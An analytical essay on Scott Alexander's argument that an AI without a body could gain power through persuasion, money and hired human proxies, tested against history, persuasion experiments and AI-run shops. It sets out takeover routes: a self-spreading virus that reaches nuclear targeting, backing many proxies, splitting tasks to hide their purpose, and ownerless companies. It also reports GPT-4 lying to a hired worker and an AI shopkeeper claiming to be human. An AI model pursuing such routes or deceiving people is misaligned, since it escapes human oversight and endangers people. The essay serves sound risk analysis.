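# Scott Alexander's "No Physical Substrate, No Problem": can an AI without a body gain power?

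## The objection that an AI without a body is harmless, and Alexander's answer

Scott Alexander published the blog post "No Physical Substrate, No Problem" in April 2015 to answer people who think an AI can do little harm as long as it has no body. He replied that people mostly exercise power through money, persuasion and other people, and that none of these needs a body. A disembodied AI runs on computers and acts only by sending text, code, payments or other data. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, considers such an AI that could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer.

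The people Alexander was answering have a point. Software produces symbols, and it can't lift a crate or fire a rifle. Physical action takes a motor or a muscle, and people control both. A program might design a terrible weapon, but somebody with a workshop would have to decide to build it, and that person could always refuse. On this view, an AI would become dangerous only if people gave it robots, so they could stay safe by withholding them.

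Alexander gave a good version of this objection in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a question-and-answer introduction to AI risk that covers much of the same ground as the blog post. His imagined doubter grants that the AI may be far smarter than Einstein, but says it is still one program in a supercomputer somewhere. An enemy government might get it to invent superweapons, but in that case "the problem is the enemy government, not the AI per se". This last argument is clever because it blames every physical harm on whichever human carried it out, and so never on the program.

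A US congressman gave a cruder version of the objection when he argued for light regulation of AI, saying that its possible harms did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". The writer Matthew Butterick quotes him in the essay *Domination* and agrees that the robot army is outlandish, but on economic grounds, since an AI bent on conquest would have no reason to build humanoid soldiers when simpler methods take fewer resources. Butterick uses the term "Skynet fallacy", after the AI in the *Terminator* films, for the mistake of ruling out this one resource-intensive method and concluding that there are no others.

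### The debate in 2015

Alexander is the pen name of a practicing psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. He later shut it down because a New York Times reporter was going to disclose his real name, as the newsletter Slow Boring recounts in *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*. In *SSC Discussion*, a 2015 thread about another of his posts, one reader remarked that he wrote about AI "with some frequency", though less often than about psychiatry.

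Long-term AI risk had just become a respectable subject. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Brundage (2015), reviewing it in the journal *Futures*, judged that it substantially raised the standard of writing on the subject, which until then had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited collections and books by journalists. Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had all publicly expressed worry. Much of the press replied that they did not work in AI. *Popular Science* ran a piece headlined "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better". The expert usually quoted on the other side was Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, and who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

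Alexander thought this coverage was lazy. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, also from 2015, he complained that the stories kept quoting the same few skeptics, and he drew up a counter-list of prominent researchers who took the risk seriously, among them Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. He also cited a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom in which AI researchers, on average, put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2040 and 90% by 2075. (He noted that people who already took the idea seriously may have been likelier to respond.)

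The skeptics' arguments hardly involve bodies. As Alexander read them, the skeptics had two points: that human-level AI was nowhere near, and that anyone demanding a ban on AI research was an idiot. He said he agreed with both. The objection that an AI without a body is harmless doesn't depend on dates. If it is sound, it applies to a brilliant machine that arrives tomorrow as much as to one that arrives in 2075, and the quarrel over timing becomes much less interesting. The objection is therefore much more ambitious than Ng's claim, and it rests on an idea about how power works rather than on a forecast about computers.

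### From lions to human civilization

The *Superintelligence FAQ* defines a superintelligence as "a mind that is much more intelligent than any human", usually a hypothetical future AI. Before discussing bodies, Alexander argues that AI might go from below human level to far above it in perhaps days or weeks. So the machine he has in mind is as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot, and the strength of the rest of his case depends partly on that assumption.

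Alexander starts with the example of lions, which are bigger, stronger and faster than people. Yet people keep lions in zoos, hunt them for sport and have brought them close to extinction. People have done this with only one advantage over lions, their intelligence.

Alexander himself raises the obvious objection that civilization beat the lions, and no individual did. One human in the middle of a pride, with no raw materials for building anything, gets "ripped to shreds". A lone superintelligence with no hands looks a lot like that human. This is a better objection than the one about the single program in its supercomputer, because someone can accept that intelligence wins in the long run and still point out that it needs something to work with.

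Central to Alexander's case is his answer that a lone superintelligence has around it "the entire context of human civilization and technology", while a human among lions has only animals that can't understand him. Factories, laboratories, banks and armies already exist and respond to messages. The human would have to build all of these from nothing while the lions interfered, but the AI only has to get some of them to do what it wants. Alexander describes two ways it might.

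One way an AI without a body could gain power is by persuading people. Alexander sees no reason to expect an AI to be the nerd people tend to imagine, brilliant with technology and hopeless with people. Persuasion is a skill, though a different one from proving theorems, and a mind far beyond ours might match or exceed the charming sociopaths who win followers without having normal emotions. His example is Hitler, who used oratory and a feel for people's darkest prejudices to take over a continent. Alexander also raises the possibility of a pattern of buzzes and hums that would put any listener into a suggestible trance. He admits that this sounds silly to him, but adds that nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions. His case would be stronger without the trance example. The comparison with lions is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it could defend any scenario equally well,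 so it gives no support to this one.

The other way is technical. The AI writes a virus that infects every computer in the world and fills their spare memory with parts of itself, which link up into complete copies. It now controls all the computers, including those that target nuclear weapons, so it can force people to bargain and obtain enough resources to set up its own industrial base. The step to the missiles is the weakest in the story, since Alexander just assumes that a virus on the internet would reach the machines that aim them. The doubter had assumed that an AI would need robots before it could gain power, but here the AI uses power it already has to get its physical equipment. Alexander only needs to show that an AI can start without a body and acquire the means to act physically later.

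Both stories rely on a lower-bound argument, which holds that if a human managed something with given means, a more capable mind with the same means could do at least as much. Alexander calls Hitler a lower bound on how bad a superintelligent persuader could be, and Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, a lower bound for a superintelligent programmer with internet access. The argument is attractive because it needs no theory of what a superintelligence would be like. But it works only if the AI has the same means as the human and is better at the particular skill that led to the human's success, and Alexander spends very little time on either condition in the FAQ.

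Alexander also considers whether careful people could keep the machine isolated. He imagines a superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. He concludes that it would be possibly safe but definitely useless. People build these machines to get something out of them, such as a cure for cancer. If the experts ask for the cure and get one, they will mass-produce a chemical the machine designed and inject it into millions of people. If they never ask, some other team will build a second superintelligence, and then a third.

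The cave is a better argument than the virus, and it bears more directly on whether an AI needs a body. The AI in the cave doesn't hack anything or need to fool anyone with a speech. Chemists synthesize the drug and nurses inject it because the machine's purpose was to produce things for people to act on. The doubter was right that people can always decline to build what the program designs, but if they declined every time, they would have no reason to run it. To accept some of its designs, they need a way to tell which are safe, and they may not have one for a drug designed by a mind so far beyond their own.

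### The argument in four steps

Without the lions and the virus, the reasoning comes to this:

1. Most large physical effects of human making come from people who are following instructions or working for pay.
2. Anyone can send instructions and payments without using a body.
3. A capable AI could come to have its instructions followed and its payments funded.
4. So the lack of a body does not make an AI harmless.

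The first premise is close to a truism. The head of a construction company doesn't pour the concrete, and a general may go through a war without firing a shot. The premise adds the idea of a human proxy, a person who carries out physical or social acts for an AI, whether paid, persuaded, deceived or willing. The nurse with the syringe is a willing proxy. A courier who takes a job by email and never learns that a program wrote the email is a deceived one. The doubter's rule that whoever does the deed is responsible for the harm works tolerably well for an enemy government with its own plans, but badly for a courier who has no plan and doesn't know about the AI's.

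The second premise is a fact about how offices and banks work. In 2016 Alexander still had to argue that someone would connect a powerful AI to the internet, and he pointed out that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol that March, had been connected. Few people need persuading of this now that companies sell AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions such as browsing, writing email or buying things.

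The argument removes only one reason for thinking AI is harmless. A person can accept all four steps and still think that capable AI is a long way off, that its makers will give it decent goals, or that they will catch it and switch it off in time. The steps give no reason to think an AI would want power. That takes a separate argument about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, and at this point in the FAQ Alexander asks the reader to suppose that the machine is hostile. The steps also don't show that an AI that wanted power would succeed in gaining it. The examples of the lions and the missiles suggest that it might, but the argument about bodies doesn't depend on them, even if a reader finds them far-fetched.

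The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise. Anyone with an email address can order a general to invade Belgium, but Hitler was dangerous because people did what he told them. A skeptic who concedes that an AI doesn't need hands can still object that nobody would obey it, which is a much stronger objection. Similarly, a program can easily fill in a payment form, but it can't pay unless there is money in the account. According to Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, the first machines with superhuman intelligence would be expensive and use enormous amounts of electricity, so they would need to earn money just to keep running.

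The word "capable" also leaves open how capable the AI has to be. If only a mind as far above ours as ours is above a lion's could get people to obey and fund it, the argument is about a hypothetical machine, and people can go on feeling safe around lesser ones. If modest skill and a bank account are enough, the argument applies much sooner. Alexander wrote about the first kind of machine, but his two lower bounds were both humans, and he said of Nakamoto that "he wasn't even superintelligent". The third premise therefore depends on how such people came to be obeyed or paid, and on how much of that a program could copy.

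## Leaders who ruled through other people

Hitler, whom Alexander treats as a lower bound on how persuasive a superintelligence could be, conquered mostly by talking and signing documents while other people did the physical work. When German troops crossed into Belgium on 10 May 1940, he was at a headquarters on the German side of the border. Over the previous months he had listened to briefings, argued with his generals, chosen a plan that one of them had drafted, and set the date. Staff officers turned the plan into orders, railwaymen moved the divisions, and soldiers did the fighting.

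Many of these people obeyed because they believed in Hitler, and nearly all of them drew pay. Later that summer he began giving his field marshals 4,000 reichsmarks a month, tax free, on top of their salaries. Some also obeyed out of fear, mostly of other followers. A soldier who refused to march would face other soldiers at a court martial, and an officer who grumbled had to wonder which colleagues would report him.

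Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, thought in the autumn of 1939 that an attack in the west would be a disaster. He discussed a coup with other officers and reportedly carried a pistol to his meetings with Hitler, but he never used it. The plotters worried, among other things, that younger officers and the troops wouldn't follow them against Hitler. So Halder obeyed partly because he expected everyone below him to obey, and his obedience gave them another reason to expect each other to obey.

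On 20 July 1944 this expectation broke down for a few hours. Officers set off a bomb at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, announced that he was dead, and sent orders from Berlin by teleprinter and telephone. On those orders, German soldiers in Paris arrested the city's SS men, and Major Otto Ernst Remer's guard battalion sealed off the government quarter in Berlin. Goebbels then put Remer on the telephone with Hitler, who asked whether Remer recognized his voice and told him to crush the revolt. Remer did, and by early the next morning its leaders in Berlin were dead or under arrest.

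Remer heard only Hitler's voice from East Prussia, but he recognized it because he had met Hitler, who had decorated him the year before. The case therefore supports Alexander's argument less than it seems to. The plotters' false messages also worked for a while because they came from real generals over the army's own network, and a stranger with a teleprinter would have failed.

David Hume explained this kind of power in his 1741 essay "Of the First Principles of Government". The governed always outnumber their governors and so have force on their side, which means rulers can rely only on opinion. By opinion Hume meant mainly beliefs about who has a right to rule and whether people benefit from the government they have. Even a Roman emperor, who might drive his subjects like animals, had to lead his guards by their opinion. Hume considered fear secondary because a tyrant is one man and "his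 bodily force can reach but a small way". Any further power he has depends on what people think, or on what they presume others think.

In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp took Berlin with a brigade of armed men and declared himself chancellor. But officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money and the workers went on strike, and he fled within a week. His failure is hard to reconcile with the view that power depends mainly on physical force.

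### What a dictator has that a program lacks

*Memetic Judo #2*, a later list of ways an AI could act without a body, includes a one-line version of the argument, which its author got from Karl von Wendt: if an AI couldn't significantly change the world without a body, neither could a human dictator. This overlooks how a dictator's body helps him even though his own strength hardly matters. Hitler filled beer halls, shook hands and stared people down, and everyone who met him knew he was a person. He also took over things that already existed. He joined a small party in 1919 and built it up, conservative politicians talked President Hindenburg into making him chancellor in 1933, and the office came with a civil service, a police force and an army. The lower-bound argument holds only if the AI has the same means as the human, and it starts with very few of the ones listed here.

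In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks power comes from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate. His examples are Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Patel says that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, which is not what anyone means by the word. He accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but doubts that training AI to be very good at tasks like coding brings it much closer to power.

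One of Patel's readers answered that an AI might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. It might, and no dictator ever had that advantage. But the reply leaves out legitimacy. A general who gets an email from a stranger telling him to invade Belgium has no more reason to obey if the stranger is brilliant and has a thousand copies.

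Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s give a rough idea of how much it matters that the person giving orders is in the room. He told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, in steps up to 450 volts. With the experimenter in the room, 26 of 40 went to the maximum. When he gave his orders by telephone, nine of 40 did, and some of the others gave weaker shocks than he had asked for and lied about it. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 people, and found that 43.6% gave the maximum shock. The experimenter's distance and legitimacy were two of the eight factors that affected obedience. People still obeyed in a milder recent version, reported in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), where 36 of 40 people in one condition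 pressed every switch up to 150 volts.

So being in the room helps a great deal in getting people to obey. Still, in Milgram's experiment, nine of 40 people gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous shocks when the experimenter instructed them by telephone, though he had first introduced himself in person, at Yale, in a lab coat. A dictator needs most people to obey him most of the time, but an AI that can easily contact thousands of people could do some kinds of damage even if only a small minority obeyed.

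### Stephen Hawking's cat

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski doubted that intelligence gets anyone to comply. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his site Idle Words, he asked how Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a cat carrier. Hawking could model the cat's mind and study what motivates cats for years, but he couldn't make the cat go in if it didn't want to. Ceglowski chose Hawking because an AI would also begin without a usable body and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants". He added that even an able-bodied Einstein would have to use brute force on the cat, and might well lose.

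Hawking could have asked a nurse, a student or a family member to put the cat in the carrier. Ceglowski comes close to conceding this in his remark about talking to people. The example supports Alexander, because Hawking was about as close as a human gets to a mind that acts only by sending messages, and he got a great deal done.

But the nurse helped Hawking because he was famous, she knew him, it was her job, and the request was harmless. If he had asked her to poison the neighbors, his knowledge of physics wouldn't have persuaded her. Ceglowski's objection is therefore weak as an argument that an AI needs a body, but better as an argument that people might not obey one, which is close to Patel's objection.

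Alexander's other animal example is from 1932, when Australian soldiers with machine guns went after emus that were ruining farmers' crops. The emus scattered, and the soldiers failed. Alexander doesn't mention that the government later did much better by paying a bounty. People claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934.

### Luck, rivals and several proxies at once

Alexander picked Hitler because Hitler succeeded. This invites a selection effect, in which we judge how easy something is from those who managed it and ignore those who failed. Suppose 1,024 equally gifted agitators each try to take over a country. Each has to survive ten crises, with a 50% chance of surviving each one. On average, one of them survives all ten. Biographers write about him, and readers conclude that a man with his gifts can take over a country. But the other 1,023 had the same gifts, and each man's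 chance of success was less than 0.1%.

A much better persuader, with a 75% chance of surviving each crisis, would have about a 5.6% chance of surviving all ten (0.75^10). That's a huge improvement, but this persuader would still usually fail. A lower bound taken from a winner shows what is possible with given means, but gives very little information about how likely it is.

Hitler's career had many of these crises. His first coup attempt, in 1923, ended in gunfire and a prison sentence, but friendly authorities let him serve less than nine months of it. His party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.3% in 1930, after the Depression had begun, and better oratory can't explain so large an increase in two years.

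*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about AI and political power, takes on both luck and a related objection, that rivals push back. The essay's author had been arguing with a friend who believed that there is something like an efficient market for power. Software can be fine one minute and hacked the next, but people notice when something odd is happening, and they adapt and resist. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers that an AI could choose "a portfolio of human proxies" and double down on those who make progress. Most people with such ambitions fail, the author agrees, but Lenin also failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could wait too. Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans long before carrying them out, which is hard to square with pure luck. (The author concedes that Bonaparte was more of an opportunist.)

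We can test this reply on the invented agitators. If an AI backs 50 proxies who each have a 5.6% chance, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. With 50 proxies of ordinary ability it is only about 5%, so skill and numbers both matter. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose five of the ten crises depend on events that affect every proxy alike, such as a depression or a lost war. Then all the proxies survive those five together or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds can't rise above about 24%, however many the AI backs.

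Pushback makes this worse for the AI, because people learn from failed attempts. If the police catch one proxy and read his messages, they may find the other 49, and rival politicians can copy whatever worked. Using 50 proxies protects the AI fairly well against bad luck, but less well against opponents who know what to look for. An AI that hid its role well might still keep them from discovering it for some time.

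### What the persuasion experiments measured

Until recently, arguments about AI persuasion had to rely on historical examples like these, but there are now large experiments. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Some opponents were given personal details about the participant, such as age and politics. When GPT-4 with these details and the human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. However, an *Author Correction* (2026) reported that GPT-4 with the details was not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without them (P = 0.07), so the experiment does not establish that AI's edge comes from tailoring messages to the person, as many people had concluded.

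A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average, and rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. One version of GPT-4o moved people by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Personalization added less than half a point on average. Extra training in persuasion did much more, making models as much as 51% more persuasive. The best of eight prompting strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence, made it 27% more persuasive than a basic prompt did. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

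*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could prepare in advance and win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 people who competed in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI. AI also increased real donations to Save the Children, relative to a control conversation, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

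The AI won largely by volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and made it write short messages, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Producing so many checkable claims so quickly is a superhuman skill, but Alexander was thinking of a different one, the kind of appeal that drew crowds to the Nuremberg rallies.

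The effects also faded. In the 2025 experiment with 19 models, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with the debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

All these people were paid to talk with a persuader. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as they liked. For eight weeks, some got a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the policy question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations,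 or 21 points. The covert version had little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

Hitler had to get people's attention before he could persuade them, and he did it by getting them into a hall. An AI can be very persuasive when it has someone's attention for ten minutes, but it also has to get that attention first, and doing so covertly seems to remove most of the persuasive effect.

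### From a changed opinion to obedience

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, with 14,779 people altogether, in which AI models urged people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

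That second result better matches how political leaders work. Hitler spent much of his time speaking to people who already half agreed with him, and he got them to act. Still, a signature requires only a name and an email address, while Remer's men might have had to shoot at other Germans. No experiment here tested whether people would take orders from an AI for months, at some risk to themselves and against their friends' wishes.

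Opinion surveys may also measure the wrong thing. Halder thought the attack in the west was a terrible idea, but he helped plan it. Many of Milgram's volunteers protested and still kept pressing the switches. Hume argued that a ruler's power rests on people's opinions about who has the right to command and whether others will obey. Someone can change his mind about basic income without changing those opinions. An AI could be an excellent debater and have no authority, while an AI that took over a trusted person's account might be obeyed without persuading anyone.

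People sometimes act on a model's behalf out of attachment, without being told to. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who liked GPT-4o's warmth protested on social media, signed petitions and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Some wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying users.

This example is limited, because the users organized the campaign themselves to bring back something they enjoyed, much as fans campaign to save a television series. But they helped keep a model running, which a misaligned AI might well want people to do, and GPT-4o was far from superintelligent. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagined a likeable AI, not necessarily a smart one, that attracted a few talented people and got them to work together on its behalf. The same reader had noticed that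 the engineers and security experts most useful to such an AI seemed unusually resistant to falling for a chatbot. GPT-4o's admirers could write petitions, but they didn't control the servers, and OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite their renewed protests.

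## Money made online and people hired with it

Alexander uses Satoshi Nakamoto as a lower bound for a superintelligent programmer. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes him as somebody who turned one post on an internet forum into a multibillion-dollar fortune. People used his invention even though he had no crowds, no office and no recognizable voice, and he never had to make anyone obey him. A disembodied AI could start with about as much, so it resembles Nakamoto more than Hitler.

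The FAQ makes this sound easier than it was. Nakamoto wrote working software as well as a design, and he collected his coins after releasing the software to the public, though the FAQ puts this before the release. People earn new bitcoin by having their computers help run the network, which is called mining. Bitquery's *How much bitcoin does Satoshi own, and has any of it moved?* (2026), an audit of Bitcoin's public ledger, traces the coins to one machine that mined for about 16 months from January 2009. The coins were worth little when the machine stopped. Just afterward, in May 2010, a programmer in Florida paid 10,000 bitcoin for two pizzas, a price at which Nakamoto's million or so coins would have bought about 200 pizzas.

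They are worth more now. Bitquery counted 1,023,352 bitcoin that had never moved by 1 September 2026, worth about $79 billion that day. Arkham's *Top BTC Holders* (2026) put Nakamoto's holdings at 1.096 million bitcoin, worth around $90 billion, in mid-October. Published estimates range from about 600,000 to 1.17 million coins, depending on how strictly researchers apply a pattern in the numbers that the machine wrote into the ledger. The pattern identifies a machine, not a person, and Bitquery calls the link to Nakamoto strong but circumstantial.

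Of the roughly 1.1 million bitcoin on the public list of Nakamoto's presumed coins, only 1,550 have ever moved, and none have since December 2017. Nakamoto may be dead, or he may have lost the passwords. Either way, he has hired nobody with this money, so it is evidence about getting money and not about using it. He would also have trouble spending it quietly. On the morning of 20 September 2024, somebody moved 250 bitcoin dating from early 2009, and by the afternoon a researcher was checking whether they were Nakamoto's. If he tried to sell a million coins, the price would fall long before he finished.

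One success on this scale is weak evidence that anyone could repeat it. Before Bitcoin, the digital cash company DigiCash went bankrupt, and a scheme called b-money never got past the proposal stage. Thousands of people have launched coins since, and most of those coins are close to worthless. Even someone with exactly Nakamoto's abilities couldn't do it again, because Bitcoin already exists.

An ordinary programmer who works from home would make a better lower bound, because millions of people earn a living by sending in text and code, so the example isn't cherry-picked. Ten programmers who each bill $100,000 a year together bring in $1 million, and an AI that did the work as well could in principle earn the same. But clients who use an AI for this work pay the company that runs it, not the AI.

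### What $1 million buys

At $20 an hour, $1 million buys 50,000 hours of work. A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, so that is 25 working years: one person for 25 years, say, or 25 people for one year. Nakamoto's coins, if he could sell them all at the September price, would pay almost two million people for a year. (I.e. $79 billion divided by $40,000, ignoring taxes, tools and the cost of finding people.)

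Many retired dentists have $1 million, and that doesn't make them dangerous. An AI with the same sum would be worse off than they are in some ways, because money doesn't buy loyalty, secrecy, legal standing or a bank account in the AI's own name.

An AI can hire people online, but paying them doesn't guarantee that they will do what it wants. A worker may leave for a better-paid job, do the work badly, or take the money and call the police. Hitler paid his field marshals well, but he could also have them shot. An AI that its workers know only by email has no such power over them.

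Secrecy gets harder with every person hired. An AI could try to hide a job's purpose from its workers by splitting the job into errands too small to reveal it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, warns that strangers could each report one harmless fact about somebody's day without knowing that an AI agent was combining the facts into a record of that person's movements. This is a serious worry for surveillance, but splitting up the work would be much less effective at hiding the purpose of a weapons plant, because the people building it can see what is around them.

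The same lawyer points out that an AI agent has no legal identity. It can't sue a supplier or be sued by a worker, so any contract has to belong to a developer, a company or a platform. US state legislatures have started to debate whether an AI may own property or go to court, according to a podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Banks have to know who their customers are, and a program has no identity documents. Bitcoin avoids this problem because whoever holds the secret key can spend the coins, but landlords and most employees want ordinary money.

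A company might solve both problems. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined one that replaced its workers with machines, handed its decisions to computers and bought back its own stock until it had no owners. According to JURIST, he argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this. An AI in charge of such a company could lease property and hold a bank account in the company's name. But people would first have to found the company, then either choose to give up control of it or lose control without noticing.

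In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander himself described a business that would manage without the law, an automated version of Uber that took payment in bitcoin and offered a share to anyone who lent it computing power. He thought the government could arrest the programmer but couldn't destroy the business "short of arresting every driver and passenger". That seems too strong, because police could fine a few hundred drivers and most of the others would stop driving for it. In the same post he expected humans to remain the "stockholders of last resort", because people have to fund the first companies. So far, people have funded every AI-run business described below.

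### AI shopkeepers and their staff

In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by chat and email. People from Andon Labs did the physical work for an hourly fee. The Decoder reported that Claudius turned down $100 for a product worth $15. Claudius also let Anthropic's staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

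Six months later, in December 2025, Anthropic published results from a second phase with newer models, better tools and shops in three cities. Most of the loss-making weeks had gone. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* noted that the AI still ran into legal problems and customers still manipulated it. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who had a machine of their own, talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation. This reverses Alexander's story, in which the AI persuades humans.

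In a larger experiment, Andon Labs then signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna chose the shop's name and look, picked the stock, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026), based on a visit in April, reports that the staff greet customers and restock the shelves.

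The shop has lost money. By mid-September about $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, according to an SFGATE reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and sales came nowhere near paying for the computing Luna used. If the shop keeps losing about $8,000 a month, the money will run out in the spring of 2027, with roughly two years left on the lease. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reported that the rent is $7,500 a month, so Andon Labs has committed $270,000 in rent alone, nearly three times what it gave Luna to spend.

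Luna has fairly little power over its staff. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended parting ways with the employee only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, which they could do because Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees everyone's pay.

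A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he felt he was more or less running the shop himself, with the AI, Luna, keeping a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also mistook an electrical cover fixed to the floor for a loose coaster and kept asking him to remove it. He still thought Luna was a decent manager and flexible about time off.

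Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm in a similar way. The AI posted the job ads, screened the applicants, interviewed them by telephone and made the offers, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Swedish labor inspectors examined the café and passed it. The AI was worse at ordering supplies. In its first week of stocking the café, it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and the baristas eventually put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame, according to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

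Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that he didn't think humans could do much better than the AI at running a vending machine. He may be right about vending machines, and results improved between the two phases of Project Vend, which is a good reason not to give the eggs too much weight.

Better models will probably order fewer of them. But even an AI that ran the shop perfectly would be using Andon Labs' lease, permits and payroll. The staff take instructions about shelves and shifts from an AI, knowing that a company of humans will pay them no matter what the AI decides. Nobody has tested whether they would stay if the company left. Human backing also doesn't guarantee that an AI will manage people well. The journalist Evan Ratliff, who started a company run by AI agents, told Scientific American that an agent's attempt to supervise a human intern "went poorly".

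### Truth Terminal's bitcoin

Truth Terminal is closer to the Nakamoto story, because its money came over the internet from strangers. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and performance artist, built the bot and let it post on X from June 2024. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen found it funny, negotiated with it in public and, on 9 July, sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address it had posted. In October an anonymous developer created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts. Truth Terminal promoted it, many traders bought it, and the coins' total value passed $400 million.

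Neither Ayrey nor the bot created GOAT, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. IQ.wiki valued the bot's own holdings at that stage, including coins it received during the craze, at about $832,000. That was roughly 0.2% of the headline figure, which many people took to mean that an AI had made itself hundreds of millions. The holdings later reached the millions, as Walker (2025) reports in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*.

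Ayrey held the wallet and said he would transfer it to a trust. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that he also filtered the bot's posts before they went out. He could have switched the bot off at any time. Protos argues that Andreessen knew he was giving money to a man. Ayrey was the legal recipient and controlled the wallet, but Andreessen wouldn't have sent him $50,000 without the bot. The selection effect applies here too, since thousands of other bots post on X and no billionaire sends them anything.

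### Hiring people by the task

In a 2023 safety test, before these businesses existed, OpenAI's GPT-4 asked a worker hired online for help with a step it couldn't do and gave a false reason for needing help. On 1 February 2026, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people, after building it in a day and a half, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. People list their skills and hourly rates, and AI agents search the list, post tasks and pay when the work is done.

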